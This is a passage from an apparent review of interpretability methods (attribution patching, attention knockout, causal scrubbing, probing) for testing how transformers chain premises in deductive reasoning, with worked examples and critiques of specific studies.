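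A high score means that the chosen paths are enough, but the model may also use others. If a model decided by the majority vote of several identical components, any majority of them would score 100%. Likewise, if a model ran both proofs of C in the seven-premise problem, the paths from P1, P2 and P3 would get a perfect score alone, and so would the paths from P6 and P7.

### Estimating thousands of edges with gradients

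GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges between its components, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that exhaustive patching needs a run of the model for each one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass. For an edge that carries the vector e,

effect(e) ≈ (e corrupted − e clean) · gradient of LD with respect to e

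The gradient measures how fast the logit difference would change if the vector moved slightly, and the formula treats that rate as constant all the way to the corrupted value. The method then ranks the edges by the size of this score and keeps the top ones. On two of three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had mapped by hand, this ranking recovered the circuit better than a method based on actual patching.

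The individual scores were much less reliable than the ranking. In a small model where Syed and colleagues could compute both, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to overstate them about twofold. They suggest using the estimates to discard most edges, then patching the rest properly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another failure, in which a component that matters gets a small score because the gradient is close to zero at the clean value. This could well happen in a deduction model that strongly encodes "A is true", since a small change has no effect but a full switch to "A is false" flips the answer. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

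A more basic problem for premise edges is that most of these methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. The same head might read P1 at the end of P2 and at the answer position, and these are different edges in a causal tree. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. Scores with opposite signs at different positions cancel, so an important edge can look useless. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, preventing cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to a different sample of sentences replaced 3.9%.

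Haklay and colleagues' method scores edges between particular positions, including the separate effects of a position's query, key and value. To compare prompts of different lengths, it groups tokens into spans that play the same role in each prompt, such as the subject of a sentence. In a deduction problem, the spans could be the starting fact, the condition of the first rule and the end of that rule. They tested the method on three tasks that don't involve deduction, where it gave a better trade-off between the size of a circuit and how well it reproduced the model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per edge for all positions when it searches for circuits, and leaves position-aware discovery to future work.

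### Blocking attention instead of corrupting it

Attention blocking, also known as attention knockout, tests a dependency without a corrupted prompt by stopping one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model completes a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In every head across a window of neighbouring layers, they set the raw attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, which makes the resulting attention weight zero. The window covered nine of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and they moved it through each model's layers.

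Blocking the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other words in earlier layers cut the probability by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation before the subject. Unlike activation patching, which would locate the information, blocking shows the layers at which it moves between positions.

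To test the edge from P1 to B, a researcher blocks the end of P2 from attending to P1 in a window of layers around layer 4. This should make the chain model fail but not the gather model. Blocking the answer position from attending to P1 around layer 10 should make only the gather model fail. Three features of the method make the result harder to interpret.

The window of blocked layers has to be wide enough. If a model reads P1 in layers 4, 5 and 6, blocking attention to P1 in only one of them may not change the answer. A very wide window blocks all of these reads but shows less precisely which layers they happen in.

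Information can also bypass the block through other tokens. Suppose a head has already copied "A is true" from P1 to the word "implies" in P2. The end of P2 can then get it from there, so the edge from P1 looks unimportant even though B depends on it. In the five-premise prompt, blocking P1 from every token of P2 prevents this. The problem is worse for the answer position, because every token between P1 and the end of the prompt could hold a copy.

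Finally, blocking attention to A hides both its truth value and the presence of a sentence there, and it increases the remaining attention weights. If a head gave P1 a weight of 0.6, blocking P1 multiplies all its other weights by 2.5. Bakalova and colleagues found a possible example of this problem while studying how Gemma-2 models infer a task from worked examples, such as a list of countries with their capitals. An earlier study had cut attention to and from the separators between inputs and outputs, which hurt performance. Bakalova and colleagues instead replaced the content passing through the separators with content from a corrupted prompt that had the same layout, which did little harm. They conclude that the separators indicate that there is a template but need not carry information about the task, although they caution that the earlier study used a different template.

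They also applied tests between positions to every edge. In the 2B model, a circuit in which each example separately passes its information to the end of the prompt kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on two others. With ten examples in the prompt, adding edges between examples brought the circuits to at least 90% on all five tasks.

### Controls for a blocked edge

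Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran an unusually full set of controls. Their model, Laya, reads a text together with several answer options, each with a name and a description, and scores each option from a marker token in front of it. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description on 66.9% of a sample of 320 questions. They suspected that the markers read the names directly, so they blocked attention from the markers to the names in windows of four of the model's 28 layers. In the table, the shortcut rate is the share of questions on which the model follows the name.

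| Test | Result in Laya | Counterpart for the edge from P1 to B |
|---|---|---|
| Block marker from name, layers 14 to 17 | Shortcut rate falls from 66.9% to 16.2% | Block the end of P2 from P1 |
| Block marker from the question, the text or other options | Rate changes by at most 5.9 points in any window | Block the end of P2 from a distractor |
| Block a possible detour, from description tokens to name tokens, in all layers | No drop in the rate | Block the other tokens of P2 from P1 |
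| Score the same block on unaltered questions | Accuracy goes from 90.3% to 90.0% | Check that the model still answers "is E true?" |
| Repeat on sets of options not used to choose the layers | Rate falls from 75.0% to 19.4% | Repeat with new problems |

For the distractor control, a researcher would first have to move "D is true" in front of P2 in the running prompt. P4 and P5 come after P2, so the end of P2 can't attend to them, and blocking attention to them there would do nothing in any model.

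Another control by Khan and colleagues checks that the intervention can push the answer the other way. When they blocked the markers from attending to the descriptions in the same layers, the shortcut rate on the second group of options rose from 75.0% to 90.6%. A block that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to raise one kind of answer and lower another depending on which edge it cut. The sweep across layer windows was also necessary, because they had predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network, and a test at those layers alone would have found almost nothing.

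The Laya study also compared the effects of attention blocking with the attention weights. Across 13 windows of layers, the average weight that markers put on names correlated with the size of the causal effect (a rank correlation of 0.73, though the windows overlap). Across the 448 individual heads, a head's weight on the names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of removing that head. Laya is a bidirectional encoder and its task is labelling, so these results are weak evidence about deduction, but the same controls can be used in tests of deduction.

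### Heads that read facts and choose rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, applied path patching to written deductions. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-4. The problems combine facts such as "V is true" with rules such as "If K, C then J". Worked examples teach the model to write each step in a fixed notation that lists the known facts, picks some of them, and names the rule to apply. Most tokens in such a derivation are easy to predict. The models were least certain at three choices, and Nguyen and colleagues built corrupted prompts to target each one.

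| Change in the corrupted prompt | Choice it alters |
|---|---|
| One fact that the derivation uses | Which known fact to use next |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to add another fact to the step |
| The condition of one rule that the derivation uses | Which rule to apply |
| The search order in the worked examples | Which known fact to use next |

The last change is to the search strategy. Some examples use breadth-first search, which works through all the facts at one depth before going deeper, and others use depth-first search, which follows a new conclusion as far as it leads.

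They patched head outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run, either at the changed text or just before the choice. Heads that restored the right choice at the changed text count as reading heads, and heads that restored it just before the choice count as decision heads. In all four models, the reading heads sit in earlier layers than the decision heads. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads, and in Llama one head's output raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

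Nguyen and colleagues then used path patching to link the heads into a network. For each pair, they corrupted the earlier head, recorded how the later one changed, and put only that change into a fresh clean run. In Llama, information about the conditions of rules passes from heads in layers 11 and 12 to one in layer 19 that matches conditions against known facts. Several heads serve more than one role, including three in layers 10 and 11 that read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not freeze the heads in between when measuring the later head's change, so a link in this network may run through a third head.

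To check that the heads matter, they set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero throughout the prompt and the answer. Removing all three groups, about 3% of each model's heads, cut the share of correct steps on their own problems to nearly zero, far lower than removing a random 3% did. Performance also collapsed on ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, slightly below chance for two and three possible answers, and its output still followed the format of the reasoning but lacked the substance.

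This is good evidence that the heads are necessary for writing correct derivations in this notation, and that they matter on datasets other than the one Nguyen and colleagues used to find them. It is weaker evidence that the heads are specific to deduction, because on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing one group did no more harm than removing random heads, but removing all three groups did substantially more.

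The study comes close to testing single premise edges but does not quite do so. A link between two heads shows that one influences the other on a certain kind of choice, but not which premise a given conclusion used. Corrupting the facts is the nearest equivalent to changing P1. In the published example, however, the change also appears in the list of known facts that the derivation repeats at every step. A head that seems to read the original fact may be reading this list instead, so the edge from the original premise would need a separate test.

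### Masking one written sentence from another

The same kind of test can also be applied between sentences of written reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) measures a sentence's importance in two main ways. The first replaces the sentence with a different one sampled from the model, lets the model continue, and records how the final answers change. The second, the masking test that *ReasoningFlow* borrowed, blocks attention to the sentence and maps the dependencies between sentences. On mathematical problems, the two measures agreed well, and the most influential sentences were typically those that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

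JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the approach on legal reasoning in a five-day project. They had a language model write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, then asked other models to reason about each case and return a verdict of innocent or guilty. They resampled the 18 cases whose verdicts varied most between attempts. Here the influential sentences mostly recalled facts. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its importance under resampling (0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Most attention went to recent sentences, whether they mattered or not. JeaniceK and colleagues acknowledge that the weak correlation may partly reflect the small sample, and that averaging over all the tokens of a sentence could hide a stronger pattern on a few key words.

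The map of dependencies comes from deleting sentences instead of blocking attention to them, and deletion also shifts the position of everything that follows. Sentences depended most on the one immediately before them. There were some long-range links, such as one from the third sentence of a trace to the nineteenth, but both of those sentences mention what the prosecution says about a legal threshold, so the link may reflect the model copying its own wording and not a step of inference.

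JeaniceK and colleagues also deleted facts from the indictment, which is the closest this work comes to ablating a premise. The sentences most affected were those that restated the deleted fact, and later sentences can then draw on the restatement. To find out which inferences rest on a fact, they would have had to hide the fact and all its restatements together, which they did not have time to do.

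## Resampling tests in small transformers trained on deduction

Researchers who study a pretrained model must search for a circuit among hundreds or thousands of heads, and they often can't be sure that the model is deducing anything. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, note that the pretrained models in such studies often solve only 70% to 80% of the problems, and that the patterns found in them may reflect shortcuts. A small transformer trained from scratch on one deduction task can get almost every new problem right. It also has few enough parts that a researcher can propose a complete algorithm and check its steps with probes and interventions on the same states.

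### Swapping states that should be interchangeable

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method of the same name for testing a whole proposed algorithm. The researcher matches parts of the model to the steps of a simpler algorithm. If the match is right, certain internal states should be interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

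Suppose a researcher has many versions of the five-premise prompt. P1 is either "A is true" or "A is false", P2 is either "A implies B" or "G implies B", and the other premises vary in similar ways. The hypothesis is the chain model, in which the state at the end of P2 records whether B follows, and P1 and P2 have no other route to the answer. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

- The state at the end of P2 can come from any other prompt in which B has the same truth value.
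- Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as what the answer position reads directly from P1, can come from a random prompt.

B doesn't follow from a prompt with the premises "A is true" (P1) and "G implies B" (P2). It also doesn't follow from a second prompt with "A is false" and "A implies B", so the researcher may copy the state at the end of P2 from the second prompt into the first. The chain model still answers "false" after the copy, but the gather model reads "A is true" from P1 and "A implies B" from the end of P2, and wrongly answers "true".

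The relay model passes this swap test because the state at the end of P2 carries over both of its premises from the other prompt. To detect the relay, the hypothesis must treat the head's output and the feedforward block's output at that position as separate states, as in the path patching test for the same model.

Activation patching can show that a state matters by replacing it with one that differs in the property being tested and checking whether the answer changes. Scrubbing tests a claim about what the state contains by swapping in states that share that property but differ in others. If the claim is right, the answer should stay the same. Scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps in one run, working back from the output and picking a new donor prompt for each state. One of Redwood Research's tests combined up to 51 inputs this way.

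The score compares losses. A model's loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer, so a lower loss is better. The share of the loss that survives scrubbing is

recovered loss = (L scrubbed − L random) / (L model − L random)

where 1 means that scrubbing did no harm, and 0 means that the scrubbed model does no better than a baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. With logit differences of +4 for right answers and −4 for wrong ones, a right answer has a loss of about 0.02 and a wrong one about 4.02. Suppose scrubbing makes the model wrong on 10% of prompts. If the baseline is a model that finds "true" and "false" equally likely, with a loss of 0.69, the recovered loss is 41%. Redwood Research instead compares the model's outputs with shuffled labels, which gives a baseline loss of about 2.02 if half the answers are "true", and the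 same result scores 80%.

In the resampling method's original tests, a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance recovered 88% of the model's performance in a coarse form and 72% once it specified more of the steps. A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret such numbers.

A high score can also be misleading in two ways. A state that the model ignores passes every swap, so passing does not show that the model uses it. Scrubbing cannot distinguish properties that always occur together in the data. If P2 were the same in every prompt, B would be true exactly when A is, and a state that records A would also pass a test for B.

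### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used probing, patching and scrubbing on the same small model. Each prompt lists the 15 parent-child links of a 16-node binary tree, then gives a goal leaf and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. A link works much like an if-then rule, so the path is like a chain of rules leading to the goal. Where a node has two children, the model must work out which one leads to the goal before it writes the next step.

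The model had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 new ones. Maltoni and Ferrara later found that the published code scored individual tokens instead of whole paths. They also found that the trees were biased, because if a parent was not on the path to the goal, its child always had a higher number. They corrected both problems and retrained the model, which reached 99.9% accuracy, and they report that the original findings held.

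According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the model works backwards from the goal:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each parent's name to the token of its child, so one position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last position.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the link whose child is the goal and copies in the parent.
3. Each later layer repeats the search from the node that the previous layer found.

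Layers 2 to 6 can therefore climb five levels. On the five-premise problem, the same procedure would start at C, use P3 to reach B, and then use P2 to reach A.

Linear probes support the first step. At the child's token, a probe for the complete link had an F1 of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the parent's token, F1 reached only 0.19, because the head can't attend to the child's token, which comes later in the text. The F1 of a probe for the goal at the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

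They used scrubbing to test the climb itself. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, even if the trees differ elsewhere. They made the equivalent swap for each layer. For paths of up to five steps, the model recovered close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly fitted the hypothesis, but swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the model confidently wrong.

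The paper's baseline is easy to beat because it gives all 35 tokens in the vocabulary equal scores, for a loss of about 3.6. A model that knew only the current node's two children and guessed between them would have a loss of 0.69, which is a recovery of about 80%. The result is convincing because it is close to 100%, and a score of 80% would have meant little. The paper also describes swapping one head's output at a time, whereas the full method swaps all the heads together, so another head might have compensated for a bad swap. The failures on longer paths do show that the test can reject the hypothesis.

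### Stored subpaths that matter only for distant goals

Five levels are not enough for many of these trees, where a path can have up to 15 steps. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes and stores each short subpath at a position that Brinkmann and colleagues call a register token. Register tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as commas, or tokens whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. The last two layers can then join a stored subpath to the one that leads up from the goal.

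To check for the subpaths, they trained a linear probe on the register states after layer 4. The probe predicted which nodes each subpath contains and how those nodes connect, with an F1 of 92.82%. They derived the labels from the model's attention by following which token each head read from, so the score means that the activations and the attention patterns agree.

To test whether the model uses the subpaths, they then replaced the register states after layer 4 with states from another tree and measured the change in the logit difference. They did this at positions where the current node has more than one child, so that the model had a choice to make.

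| Steps left to the goal | Swapping head outputs between trees that share the node | Replacing the register states |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Close to 100% recovered | No effect |
| 5 | Close to 100% recovered | Minimal effect |
| 6 or more | Layers 5 and 6 no longer fit the hypothesis | Marked effect |

The same kind of decodable structure therefore drives the answer on some inputs and has no influence on others, and the probe can't distinguish the two cases. The model builds the subpaths before it reads the goal, so two prompts with the same tree and different goals should have the same subpaths in their registers. A probe would score equally well on both, although the model may need the subpaths for a distant goal and ignore them for a near one. Similarly, in the five-premise problem, a model might always derive E from P4 and P5 but use it only when the question is about E.

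Replacing the register states did not remove all of the model's ability on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that its predictions do not depend solely on the subpaths, and they attribute part of the remaining ability to a heuristic that looks one step ahead. Alongside the backward climb, the model identifies the children of the current node and favours those that are not leaves. This is often a good guess on long paths, since few nodes have a second child, but it involves no search for the goal.

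Probes at the last position could barely find this information in the middle of the network. The F1 for the current node's children was 0.00 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The F1 for whether those children are leaves was 49.71% after layer 5 and 95.76% after layer 6. The heads in the last two layers read every link except those that start at the current node. Each link they read lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. A leaf is never a parent, so its score falls. For most other nodes the two effects cancel. The current node's children don't have their scores lowered, because the heads don't read the links to them, and any child that has children of its own has its score raised.

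When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left alone what the last two heads read from the child tokens and the registers, the model recovered most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This locates the missing computation in those connections. It doesn't confirm that the heuristic describes that computation correctly, because the test left everything those connections carry unchanged. They also trained the model on shuffled lists of links but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, and they report only preliminary observations that other orders work similarly.

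### Two-hop chains with distractors

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested a pretrained model, Llama2-7B. Their prompts said that one person was the father of a second and the second was the father of a third, and the model had to complete a sentence saying whose grandfather the first person was. When they added one unrelated chain of the same form, the probability of the correct name fell by half. The model gave the name at the end of the unrelated chain nearly the same probability, as if it could identify the type of word needed but not which chain to follow.

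They then trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on prompts that mixed five such chains, each linking a source to a bridge and the bridge to an end. For about 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five ends. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%.

The guessing stage works by elimination. The model raises a word's score when the word comes second in a premise and lowers it when the word comes first. A bridge appears once in each position, so the two changes cancel out. An end appears only in second position, so its score stays high. This identifies possible answers without connecting any two premises.

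The final model does follow the chain. Layer 1 copies each premise's first item to the token of its second. In layer 2, the last position finds the bridge that has the queried source attached and copies it. In layer 3, it finds the end that has this bridge attached. The intermediate conclusion forms at the answer position, whereas in the chain model it forms among the premises.

Guo and colleagues inferred these steps mainly from attention patterns and from decoding internal vectors into words. Their only intervention on the trained transformer was to skip all the feedforward blocks, which barely changed its accuracy. This shows that the transformer's answers depend mainly on attention, but not which attention steps matter.

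They describe a simulation of the training process as a causal test. They built a simplified model with three parameters, one for the strength of each attention step, and left out the guessing mechanism. Its loss stayed flat at first and then dropped suddenly, without the gradual early improvement of the real transformer. They conclude that guessing explains the gradual improvement and that chain-following explains the sudden drop. The simulation makes that account plausible, but it doesn't test how the finished transformer solves a given prompt.

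Patching could have shown whether the model follows the chain step by step or uses a different algorithm that earlier theoretical work had proposed for the same task. In that algorithm, each end collects the source of its own chain in layer 2, and the last position finds the right end directly in layer 3, so the bridge never reaches the last position. Replacing the last position's state after layer 2 with the state from a prompt that pairs the same source with a different bridge should change the answer if the model follows the chain step by step, but not if it uses the other algorithm.

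They then went back to Llama2-7B and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The fine-tuned model answered well with up to five chains in the prompt. They had predicted this from the small model, because following a chain works for any number of distractors. They take the result as evidence that the fine-tuned model learned the same procedure. Accurate answers with more distractors rule out guessing, but other procedures that connect the premises would also produce them.

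### A circuit read without interventions

Maltoni and Ferrara studied a task closer to the five-premise problem. The prompt gives five implications, such as C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E, and asks whether another, such as A→F, follows from them. A transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no feedforward blocks learned from 3,072 examples to write out the chain in order, A→B, B→C and so on, and then a verdict of 1 or 0. It generalised almost perfectly. About 20% of training runs converged within 250 passes through the data, and Maltoni and Ferrara analysed runs that did.

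They describe three parts of the circuit:

- Rule completion: after the model has written "A→", layer 2 searches the prompt for a rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B.
- Rule chaining: after "A→B", layer 2 searches for a rule that starts with B.
- Final decision: at the end, the model checks whether the conclusion in the query appears among the conclusions it has written.

Layer 1 prepares each search by copying tokens forward by one or two positions, and the mechanism resembles an induction head. Over 4,096 new examples, the expected token received on average 99.2% of layer 2's attention during rule completion and 99.8% during rule chaining. Converting the vectors that control each search back into words nearly always gave the expected letter as the top result.

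Maltoni and Ferrara call their methods passive because they inspected the model without changing any of its states. Their evidence is better than averaged attention in a large model, because each layer has only one head, so no other head in that layer could carry the dependency. It doesn't show whether the model finds a rule by matching only its letter. They noticed that the decoded states at the start of each rule also contain traces of a comma, which suggests that the search may rely partly on position. To test the rule-completion claim, a researcher could replace layer 2's output after "A→" with its output from a prompt that has a different set of rules but still includes A→B, and check that the model still writes B.

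The evidence is weakest for the final decision. The published statistics cover only the other two parts, and the relevant attention links appeared only after the researchers lowered their display threshold from 0.4 to 0.1. The final decision needs its own test because, partway through one training run, the model wrote every chain correctly but got the verdict right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. At that stage, it could write a complete proof without using it to decide. Editing the last written conclusion in the finished model and checking whether the verdict changes would test whether the model now uses its proof.

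Without step-by-step supervision, they failed to train a model that generalised. With six layers, eight heads per layer and 150,000 examples, the transformer was almost perfect on its training data but close to chance on new problems, so it had memorised the answers. In an earlier version of the dataset, a two-layer model did succeed without written steps, but it did so by counting the distinct letters in the prompt, because the negative examples always contained one more. A shortcut also explained the results on a yes-or-no version of the tree task, where accuracy fell from 80%–90% to 50%–60% after they removed the numbering bias. If they had looked only at accuracy, they could have mistaken either shortcut for deduction.

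### What carries over to pretrained models

These studies show that transformers can learn to chain premises, but, as Maltoni and Ferrara stress, they don't show that larger models solve logical problems the same way. Some of the components do recur in pretrained models. Induction heads, for example, also copy one token next to another and then search for the pair. Gemma-2-9B's circuit in *A Implies B* likewise works back from the question to a rule, although the paper's three-layer transformers merged steps that Gemma divides among separate heads.

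The small models were readable because every name was a single token, each layer had one head, and that head often put nearly all its attention on one position. These conditions are much rarer in practice, and Maltoni and Ferrara expect their decoding techniques to work less well in larger models. A pretrained model can also answer from memory. *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* reports that models can combine two invented facts without writing out steps when both are in the prompt, but warns that apparent skill at combining real facts may depend on those facts having appeared together in training data.

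Llama2-7B's guessing doesn't show how current models behave either. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without writing out steps, while GPT-4 did far worse. Those questions rely on facts the models already know, such as Tesla's age at death, so they test a different ability from using premises in a prompt.

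Scrubbing is harder to apply outside synthetic tasks, because it needs other prompts that share exactly the property under test. A program can generate these for logic problems, but ordinary text may not contain any. Even with suitable prompts, the researcher needs a hypothesis that covers most of what the model does. A researcher who helped develop the method later wrote that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the scrubbing results.

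## Why a recovered tree and an intervention can disagree

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model stored subpaths that a probe could read whether or not the answer depended on them. Probes and interventions can disagree for several other reasons too, and the reason determines which of the two results to trust. Suppose a probe looks for the edge from P1 to B in the five-premise problem, and a researcher then disrupts that edge and watches the answer about C. Each combination of results has more than one possible meaning:

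| | Disrupting the edge changes the answer | Disrupting the edge leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the edge | The model uses the edge, or the disruption damaged something else, or it pushed the model into a state that no real prompt produces | The model represents the edge but ignores it, or a shortcut or another route supplies the answer, or later layers compensated, or the researcher intervened in the wrong place |
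| Probe misses the edge | The probe is too simple or reads the wrong layer or position, or the model uses the premises without forming B | The answer does not depend on the edge, or both tests missed it |

Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA probably belongs in the bottom-left cell, because it answered every one-rule problem correctly even though the probe mostly missed the relevant statements in long prompts. Results in the top-right cell have the most possible explanations, and each explanation needs a different test.

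### The information is present but unused

A model can hold information it does not use. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes from a model's internal states whatever a linear probe uses to predict a property, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property does not indicate how much the model relies on that property. In the same year, Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

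Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions that depend on an unstated premise. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answer "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. For each of 100 scenarios, the researchers prepared the original question, a version in which the constraint no longer applies, a version that states the constraint in one sentence, and a version with a neutral sentence instead of the constraint.

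In two open models, they trained probes on the state at the last token to tell the original questions from those without the constraint. The best probe was 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B (layer 27) and 88.0% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B (layer 20). At each model's best layer, they then patched the last-token state from the version that states the constraint into the other versions. The table shows the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, in nats (natural-log units).

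| Model | Original question, before and after patching | Constraint removed, before and after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.40, +7.78 | +1.66, +0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.49, +0.42 | +0.05, +0.07 |

The shift of 6.38 nats in Qwen3-14B multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590. The small change on the questions without the constraint suggests that the patch did not simply push the model towards the cautious answer on every question. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift of −0.07 nats is well within the noise, which the researchers put at about 3 nats. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but that this representation does not affect the decision.

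The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Stating the constraint raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, while the neutral sentence lowered it to 69.4%. The stated constraint therefore affects the answer, and the null result shows only that this effect does not run through the last token at layer 20. The paper acknowledges that patching several layers might have worked. In Qwen3-14B, the patch replaced the whole state, not just the direction that the probe reads, so that direction may not have caused the shift. The probe's reading also correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the correct answer (0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B).

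A null result is more convincing when the same intervention works elsewhere in the same model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in BAGEL, a model with one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, both feeding the same language layers. The experiments used text-only spatial tasks, such as following directions on a grid, with logic tasks as a control. In the understanding pathway, a probe on a single direction was 73% accurate, well above probes on random directions, but removing that direction harmed the spatial tasks no more than the logic tasks. In the generation pathway, weakening the corresponding direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks.

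The comparison shows that the method can detect a direction that BAGEL uses, but not that the model ignores all spatial information in the understanding pathway. When the researchers removed 16 directions from that pathway instead of one, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on logic tasks. Spatial information may be mixed with information that the model needs for other tasks, in which case this kind of removal could not isolate its effect.

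### A shortcut produces the answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on problems much like the five-premise one. Each problem had a list of facts, up to 120 if-then rules and a query that either follows from them or does not. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem up to depth 10, which proved that the architecture could do the task. They then trained it on examples from two generators. The "rules first" generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The "labels first" generator decides which statements are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies.

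| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

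BERT had learned statistical features that predict the answer within one generator's data, rather than the rules of logic, which hold whichever generator produced the problem. One such feature is the number of rules. In the rules-first data, more than half of the queries are true once a problem has more than 40 rules. Adding a rule can never invalidate an existing proof, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements however the researcher samples them. Zhang, Li and colleagues could balance the data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, but other features, such as the branching factor, still did. They argue that removing all such features together is infeasible.

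A probe can score well on a model that uses these features because the gold tree also correlates with them. Suppose a model only detects whether each rule's conclusion matches the query. In the five-premise problem, it would pick out P3, the only rule that concludes C. If nine in ten such rules in the dataset belong to the proof, a probe that labels them all as useful will be right for nine in ten of them, even though the model hasn't connected any premises. Testing the probe on new problems from the same generator won't reveal this, because those problems have the same correlation.

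Premise ablation can also appear to confirm the gold tree. For example, a model might answer "true" whenever the prompt has at least three rules. The five-premise prompt has exactly three, so deleting P2 or P3 flips the answer, just as it would if the model followed the proof. Deleting P5, a distractor, reveals the shortcut because it also flips the answer. Replacing P2 with "G implies B" reveals it too, because the answer stays "true" when the proof is broken but the prompt still has three rules.

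Testing on a second generator is a further check, but a failure is more informative than a pass. After training on both generators, BERT passed the tests on both but failed on a slightly altered version of one. The study also leaves open how often large pretrained models behave this way, since BERT learned the task from labelled answers alone. The letter-counting solution in Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments shows that the same danger persists in recent work.

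### The answer arrives by another route

Even a model that combines the premises may not follow the path that the probe found. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer with CODI, which replaces written reasoning with a fixed number of hidden vectors, here six. Each problem is a list of numbers. The running value starts as the first number, and each step multiplies it by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. The answer is the last running value, so the gold tree is a chain with one intermediate result per step.

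On two-step problems, Liang and Pan could decode the intermediate result at all six hidden vectors, while the last number in the list took a nearly direct route to the answer position. They then corrupted the second number and restored clean states one position at a time. Restoring the state at the marker token just before the hidden vectors recovered up to 100% of the accuracy. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring the later ones recovered nothing, even though the intermediate result was decodable there.

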